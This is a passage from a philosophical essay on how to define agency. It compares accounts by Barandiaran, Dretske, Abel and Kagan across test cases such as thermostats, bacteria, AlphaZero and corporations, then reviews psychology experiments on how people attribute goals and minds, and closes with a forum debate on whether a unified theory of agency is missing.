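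The two accounts also disagree about trained systems, and Dretske's does better here. AlphaZero's network contains states that indicate promising positions, and these states came to control its moves because such positions led to wins in its own games. That makes AlphaZero more like the bird than the thermostat. Programmers made winning count as success for AlphaZero, but evolution likewise made being sick count as failure for the bird.

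Barandiaran and colleagues' definition excludes AlphaZero because they hold that a system optimising an externally fixed function is not a model of agency. AlphaZero also continues to exist when it loses. A trading program that had to pay for its own computers, and stopped when the money ran out, would have something like a need to earn. But its files and chips would last without the trading, so it would still lack the mutual dependence of parts that the definition requires. It is hard to see why that difference should decide whether the program is trying to make money. It may matter more to whether losing money is bad *for* the program, which is a separate question.

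### Whether agency depends on a frame

At several points so far, the verdict has depended on a choice by the observer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions but separate having a goal from adapting in pursuit of it, which makes four. A *frame* is a set of choices, one for each condition:

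- *The boundary.* We may or may not count the stick in someone's hand as part of the person. Similarly, we can count the first layers of a neural network as part of the learner or as part of its environment, and the choice can change which policy is optimal.
- *The source of action.* Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent only relative to a choice of causal variables.
- *The goal.* Since even the zero utility function fits every behaviour, we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
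- *Adaptation.* A thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in its rule does.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, and they call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave formally defining frames and proving the claim to later work.

The first conclusion is convincing, but the second does not follow from it. Speed is also relative to a frame. A driver doing 100 kilometres an hour on the road is at rest relative to her seat. Yet the police have good reason to measure her speed relative to the road, and whether she hits a tree does not depend on the frame.

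Facts about a system can also make one frame better than another. If we drew a boundary around half a bacterium and some of the water beside it, we would have to track countless chemicals crossing the middle of the cell to predict what this object would do. The membrane is a better boundary because much less crosses it, and because the cell itself maintains it. Abel and colleagues similarly propose choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power, which would mean the choice is not arbitrary.

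Their claims about the separate conditions are also weaker than they may look. They claim that for many systems, at least two frames disagree about whether the system adapts. This doesn't show that the *good* frames disagree about every system. A human being probably counts as an agent in all the good frames. A stone counts only if we accept a goal such as rolling downhill and treat any movement as adaptation. The thermostat may well be an agent in some good frames and not in others, which would explain why people have argued about it for so long.

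Barandiaran and colleagues borrow an argument from Jonas against leaving boundaries to observers. If a thing is an individual only because an observer marks it off, then the observer must be an individual too, and would need another observer, and so on without end. This argument works against the view that observers create boundaries, but not against the more modest claim that observers need a frame to measure agency.

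### An information-processing hierarchy

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it would make agency a property of a perspective instead of the system. They propose a condition that researchers could measure in any material, from silicon to living neurons. It sorts systems into three classes by how an input *I* leads to an output *R*, apart from random noise:

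- Class I: *R* = α · *I*. The system may strengthen or weaken the input, but it has no memory.
- Class II: *R* = *T*[*I*]. The system transforms the input and may have memory, but the rule *T* is fixed.
- Class III: *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] and *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ). The rule itself changes as a result of the system's own outputs.

Only a Class III system can be an agent, though not every Class III system is one.

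Simulations of a *memristor* illustrate the classes. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. When the applied voltage rose and fell regularly, the graph of current against voltage formed a loop, because the current depended on past voltages as well as the present one. The loop stayed the same from cycle to cycle, which put the memristor in Class II. Adding a slow mechanism that adjusted the strength and baseline of the input in response to the device's recent activity made the loop drift, which put the device in Class III.

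Kagan and colleagues put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I but "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although both kinds switch fully on or off. In their thermostat simulation, a timer operates the switch regardless of the input, so the device doesn't regulate anything.

More seriously, the line between Class II and Class III depends on what we count as a device's internal state, which is the kind of choice Kagan and colleagues wanted to avoid. We can treat the adaptive memristor's adjustable strength and baseline as part of its internal state. The equations that govern this larger state never change, so the device has memory and a fixed rule, which makes it Class II. Kagan and colleagues use the same reasoning to keep the ordinary memristor in Class II, since its resistance changes but the law behind it does not.

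Their measurements can still be useful once researchers agree on which quantities belong to the rule. If one device has a drifting loop and another doesn't, that is a real difference, whatever we call it. But requiring a drifting loop for agency excludes few of the cases that cause problems for other definitions. For example, Ashby's homeostat, which rewires itself to keep four needles near the centre, would meet the requirement.

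### The eight test cases

The table applies Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, and its last column applies Dretske's test. The verdicts on the bacterium, and the last column's verdict on the thermostat, come from these writers, while the other verdicts extend what they wrote.

| System | Maintains itself as an individual? | Source of its actions? | Norms from self-maintenance? | Control gained by learning? |
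|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Arguably | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sphex wasp | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not in this routine |
| AlphaZero | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corporation | Yes, as a network of activities | Yes | Arguably, since it must stay solvent | Yes, if it learns from its losses |
| Language model | No | Depends on the boundary | No | Yes, in training |
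| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes, if habits and commitments count | Yes |

Both accounts exclude the stone and the thermostat and include the human, which most definitions fail to do. They disagree about both the bacterium and AlphaZero, because one defines agency by what a system needs and the other by how its internal states came to guide it. The wasp's routine is an unclear case even on the first account, because Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to treat a reflex that helps an animal survive but runs independently of the rest of its body.

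## Which systems people treat as agents

A definition gives a false positive only if it counts something as an agent that people ordinarily would not, so the case against many definitions depends on what people think. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s and have found that people readily see goals in simple moving shapes. They have also found that people will say a company intends something but find it odd to say that it feels something.

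### A film about two triangles

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes by photographing cardboard shapes and shifting them slightly between exposures. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and shuts like a door.

In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 female undergraduates a short film of moving geometric shapes and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly people, though two of the women saw birds. The other woman described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but by the end she was calling the large triangle "he". Nineteen of the women told a connected story. In one, two men fight over a girl, who hides in a room until the second man lets her out.

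A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as persons. Of these, 35 used words such as "aggressive" or "bad-tempered" for the large triangle, and 33 said the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. Both groups saw the same shapes, so the agreement in the second group must have come largely from the order and timing of the movements.

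The experiment has limits as evidence about agency. People familiar with animated cartoons may have taken "what happened in the picture" as a request for a story. Heider and Simmel also didn't ask participants whether they thought a cardboard triangle could really get angry.

### What infants expect

Infants don't know the conventions of cartoons. They also can't describe what they see, so researchers show them the same event until they lose interest, then change it and measure how long they look, because longer looking suggests surprise.

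*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reviews a series of these experiments that Csibra ran with György Gergely and others. In the best known, a ball jumps over a barrier to reach another ball. The researchers then took the barrier away, and the first ball either jumped as before or went straight across. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path was new. They did not look longer at the jump if the barrier had stood behind the first ball from the start, so that jumping had never served any purpose.

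When twelve-month-olds watched a ball jump over an area hidden by a screen, they looked longer if the screen came away to show empty space than if it showed an obstacle. They seem to have inferred that the ball was jumping over a hidden obstacle.

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, an early report on this research, credited infants with Dennett's intentional stance. Csibra prefers a simpler explanation, in which infants take what he calls the teleological stance. To predict the ball's path, an infant needs only the goal, the obstacles and the expectation of an efficient route. Assuming that the ball also *believes* there is a barrier and *wants* to reach its neighbour would take more work and give the same prediction. Csibra thinks the ability to attribute beliefs develops later. If he is right, people can see something as pursuing a goal before they can think of it as having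 a mind.

### Motion, efficiency and response

The psychologist David Premack proposed that infants attribute goals to anything that appears to move by itself. Csibra reports that twelve-month-olds are more likely to attribute a goal to such an object than to one that another object has launched. But infants who saw no sign of self-started motion still attributed a goal, as long as they could see that the object's path was efficient.

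Responsiveness is a different kind of cue. Twelve-month-olds will follow the "gaze" of a faceless object when it turns, if it reacts to their movements and sounds. Ten-month-olds treat an obviously mechanical robot in a similar way. Csibra thinks such reactions lead infants to look for what a movement points to, whereas efficiency leads them to look for its purpose. Infants can also detect an exchange between two other parties, and Beier and Carey (2013) conclude that they do this by a separate, more context-sensitive mechanism.

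The formal definitions include some of these cues and leave out others.

| Cue | Definitions that use something like it |
|---|---|
| Self-started motion | Rosenblueth and colleagues (the object supplies the energy), Barandiaran and colleagues (the system is the source of its activity) |
| Efficient progress towards an end | Optimal policies, the agent-and-device comparison, maximum entropy goal-directedness |
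| Adjustment to changed circumstances | Flint's optimising systems, Kenton and colleagues' test of adaptation |
| Response to another's behaviour | None requires it |

Adults must look for more than efficiency in an agent, because a dropped stone takes the shortest route to the ground without seeming like one. In *AI & Agency*, a collection of essays by Newman, Birhane and colleagues (2019), the philosopher Jon Bowen contrasts a dropped object, which stops when it reaches the ground, with a person who wants to go further down and can fetch a shovel, then a jackhammer if the shovel isn't enough.

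### Working backwards from a path to a goal

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) asked whether adults' judgements about goals follow a precise rule. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three possible goals and rated how likely each was. The proposed rule is inverse reinforcement learning, as in the example of the woman walking through the park, with a planner that usually takes the most efficient route.

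In some mazes, a wall with a gap in it stood in the dot's way. When the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be its goal, even though its latest steps were equally consistent with both. The gap would have been a shorter route to B.

Baker and colleagues compared four versions of the observer. The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and people's ratings in three experiments, with 16, 16 and 23 participants.

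| What the observer assumes | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier moment | Next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest movement matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The 0.97 is less impressive given that a crude rule about the dot's latest movement reached 0.96. The two differed mainly on a few trials like the one with the gap. The third experiment is better evidence that people think about plans. Participants watched a dot travel to its goal up to four times, then predicted its route from a new starting point. If it had made a detour through the same spot from several starting points, they expected it to pass through that spot again, unless a wall explained the detour.

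This shows how people avoid attributing trivial goals in practice. Baker and colleagues point out that any path fits some list of intermediate goals, so a perfect fit doesn't show that someone had those goals. Their model favours simple goals unless the path includes a large or recurring detour, and people's predictions followed the same pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann said that this kind of assumption, about what others are likely to want, can't come from observation.

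However, the experiments don't test whether people would call the dot an agent, because the experimenters told participants that they were watching intelligent aliens. Baker and colleagues were working on a model that would also consider whether a moving thing was inanimate, much as Orseau and colleagues later weighed agents against devices.

### Agency and experience

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, used online surveys to find out what people think minds are like. Respondents compared thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, and asked which character in each of the 78 possible pairs had more of it. The researchers collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people and looked for capacities that rose and fell together across the characters.

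The eighteen capacities fell into two groups:

- *Experience*: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.
- *Agency*: self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought.

God scored high on agency and low on experience. The two scores also correlated most strongly with different moral judgements. How much a character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience. How painful it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience.

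This result fits poorly with the formal definitions in two ways. Desire falls under experience rather than agency, although nearly every definition of an agent starts from something like a desire. The link between agency and punishment also suggests that people use the idea of agency partly to decide whom to hold responsible, a purpose no formal definition is meant to serve. Osonde Osoba, another contributor to *AI & Agency*, considers this use of the concept crucial for influencing how people behave in society.

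But "agency" is the researchers' name for a group of capacities that includes self-control and morality. They didn't ask people whether a frog is an agent, and a frog can catch a fly without either of those capacities. Their list is closer to what philosophers require for acting for reasons than to what separates a dog from a stone. The division into two dimensions is also uncertain. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the ratings and agency for only 8 per cent. *Expanding the Mind Club*, by Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau, used a wider range of 40 entities in three studies with 270 people in all, and found that a single dimension described the ratings best.

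### Corporations and robots

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural or weird it sounded to ascribe various mental states to a company. Sytsma and Machery reproduce the average ratings, where higher means more natural. Here are four of the ten.

| Sentence about Acme Corp. | Rating |
|---|---|
| It intends to release a new product this January | 6.6 |
| It believes that its profit margin will soon increase | 6.6 |
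| It has just decided to adopt a new marketing plan | 5.2 |
| It is now vividly imagining a purple square | 2.1 |

All five sentences about states such as beliefs and intentions scored 5.2 or more, and all five about conscious experience scored 4.7 or less. The sentence about a purple square makes the contrast look slightly larger than it is, because it would be an odd thing to say about anybody.

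Several studies suggest that people often mean a sentence like "Acme intends to release a product" literally, not as shorthand for what Acme's managers intend. Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents*, found that people sometimes attribute a mental state to a group as a whole. Knobe had found that people are more willing to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful. *The Group Knobe Effect* found the same pattern for groups, even when the wording ruled out a reference to each member's intentions. These findings support List and Pettit's view that a firm's goals are more than a summary of its members' goals, at least as an account of how people think. The Knobe effect also shows that people's judgements depend partly on whether an outcome is good or bad, which is not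 a factor in any of the formal definitions.

Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions*, found that people credited groups that seemed tightly knit with more agency and experience than loose ones. They credited the individual members of tightly knit groups with less agency than members of loose groups, but with just as much experience.

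Mind Hacks' *Intuitions about phenomenal consciousness* (2008) describes a study by the philosopher Bryce Huebner in which people read about a robot that behaved exactly like a human. They were willing to say that it believed triangles have three sides, but not that it felt happy when it got what it wanted. Their answers seemed to depend more on how human its body was than on whether it had a processor or a brain. A definition based on policy alone would have to treat two robots alike if they behaved the same way but had different bodies.

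### Impressions that people reject

People can see something as an agent without judging that it is one. Theriault and Young (2014) note that we can say a clock or a car has "a mind of its own" while understanding that real mental states might require a brain. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that films like Heider and Simmel's give adults an impression of mental states even when an experimenter has told them not to interpret the shapes that way. The impression resembles an optical illusion in which two equal lines still look unequal after you measure them.

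Bowen argues that we perceive goal-directed behaviour directly, because evolution gave animals senses tuned to its visible signs. This would explain why agency is so easy to recognise and so hard to define, since we see the result but not the rule that produced it. But if the rule also responds to cardboard, it detects only a sign of agency, and a good definition shouldn't copy it exactly.

People's first impressions of agency can differ from their considered judgements. Viewers of the film have a vivid impression that the large triangle is angry, but would presumably withdraw the claim if asked whether they meant it. A corporation creates no such visual impression, yet people on reflection say that it has intentions. A definition that agreed with the impressions would include the triangle and might well miss the corporation.

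Definitions that use only a record of movement tend to match our first impression. Orseau and colleagues' method would probably classify Heider and Simmel's large triangle as an agent if "catch the disc" were among the permitted goals, and it could not detect that someone was moving the cardboard by hand. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, the triangle is an agent only together with the people who made the film, because the cardboard would not adapt to anything on its own, but the film-makers would have moved it differently if they had built the house without a door. We would say the same once we knew how the film was made.

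A language model provides one of the infants' cues, because it responds to whatever anyone types, but none of the cues that depend on motion. A user who says that a chatbot "wants to help" may therefore have an impression she would reject on reflection, like the owner of a stubborn car, or she may mean it as literally as people seem to mean "Acme intends". To tell which, it would help to ask whether she would accept "it produces text that people find helpful" as a full replacement, and whether she expects the chatbot to look for another way to help if the first one fails.

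### Agents as a cluster

No single cue is necessary. Infants can treat something as an agent even if it doesn't start moving on its own, and adults talk about companies as agents even though companies don't move at all. This suggests that "agent" may be a cluster concept, meaning that clear cases have most of a set of features, such as adjusting to obstacles, learning, planning and having needs, but none is required.

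In a discussion on an AI safety forum, under the post *We are confused about agency*, one participant argued that agents are "an empirical cluster" whose typical properties include learning and planning to steer towards narrow targets. Another participant supplied a list of test cases. A nematode worm, an ant swarm, a dog, a human, Amazon and the language model Claude counted as agents, but evolution by natural selection did not. A thermostat was either a very weak agent or not one at all.

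The cluster view explains why definitions built on one feature keep meeting counterexamples. For example, Barandiaran and colleagues emphasise needs and Dretske emphasises learning, so their definitions give opposite answers about the bacterium and AlphaZero. The view's weakness is that it doesn't specify how much each feature counts, so two people can accept the same list and still disagree about a corporation without either making a mistake the other could point out. The weighting also affects another question in the thread, whether we can rule out that physics itself is an agent. According to the principle of least action, a thrown stone follows the path that minimises a certain physical quantity (strictly, a path where small changes leave that quantity almost unchanged), and this could be seen as physics' aim. Someone who gives weight to learning can rule this out, but someone who counts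 only optimisation has no obvious way to do so.

Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, shows that different sciences weigh the features of agency differently. A brainless slime mould can find the shortest path through a maze to food, and if someone cuts that path, it soon finds the next best. A control theorist sees it as a minimal agent that corrects errors, and a developmental biologist sees it as clearly pursuing a goal. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that it is an agent, because it has no memory system and no representation of its goal. Hallgren finds similar disagreements about language models and concludes that calling something an agent means choosing a model, which we should judge by how well it predicts.

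That is persuasive about the word, but some of the disagreement is about the mould itself. Hallgren says the cognitive scientist's model predicts no improvement from one maze to the next. Researchers can test this prediction, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's training.

### Whether a better theory is missing

Researchers in agent foundations often say that "we are confused about agency", usually as a reason to delay building more powerful AI until certain mathematics is done. *We are confused about agency*, written by a researcher in that field, puts the chance that "confused" is the wrong description at about 65 per cent.

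The author's main argument compares agency with life. Biologists know principles that apply to all living things, such as evolution, and limits that constrain them all, such as those of thermodynamics. They also know a huge variety of mechanisms and don't expect one short theory to cover every detail. Agency may be similar. Decision theory, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts, and together they may explain agency almost as well as evolution and genetics explain life. Expected utility works well for ideal agents, but there is no particular reason to expect an equally elegant theory of agents with limited time and memory. The author agrees that specific problems remain unsolved, such as how to build a system that reliably lets people correct it, and thinks researchers would do better to work on those directly.

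Several commenters reply that a field can have a large literature without having found its central idea. One points out that biologists before Darwin also knew a great deal, and that a biologist in 1900 knew nothing of the networks by which genes regulate one another and couldn't have named what she was missing. Another compares expected utility theory to physics before Einstein, which made accurate predictions apart from a few anomalies. Those anomalies showed that its ideas of space and time needed replacing. On this view, the cases where expected utility theory fails are the best clues to its successor.

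The author answers that physics may be a misleading precedent, because most scientific progress doesn't replace one elegant theory with another. A commenter objects that any theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal ones as the limits are removed. The author accepts this but notes that it is only a condition a unified theory would have to meet if there were one.

Neither side can prove its case in advance. The history of biology is the stronger reply to the claim that existing work is enough, because the same claim would have sounded reasonable in 1900. But the claim would sound reasonable at any stage of any science, so this history doesn't show that a particular discovery remains to be made. The difficulties with embedded agents, such as Emmy's choice between two banknotes, are better evidence, because the standard theory gives no answer or a wrong one in those cases.

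The two sides also disagree less about definitions than they may seem to. A commenter who rejects the idea that boundaries exist only in our descriptions points out that the bonds within a chair are much stronger than those between the chair and the floor, however we describe them. Similarly, the features of agents could form a real cluster, with a deeper theory to explain why they occur together, even if some cases fall between agents and everything else. Biologists can explain how a virus copies itself and why it needs a host cell without agreeing on whether it is alive. A better theory of agency might likewise explain the thermostat and the dog in the same terms, while people still disagree about whether to call the thermostat an agent.
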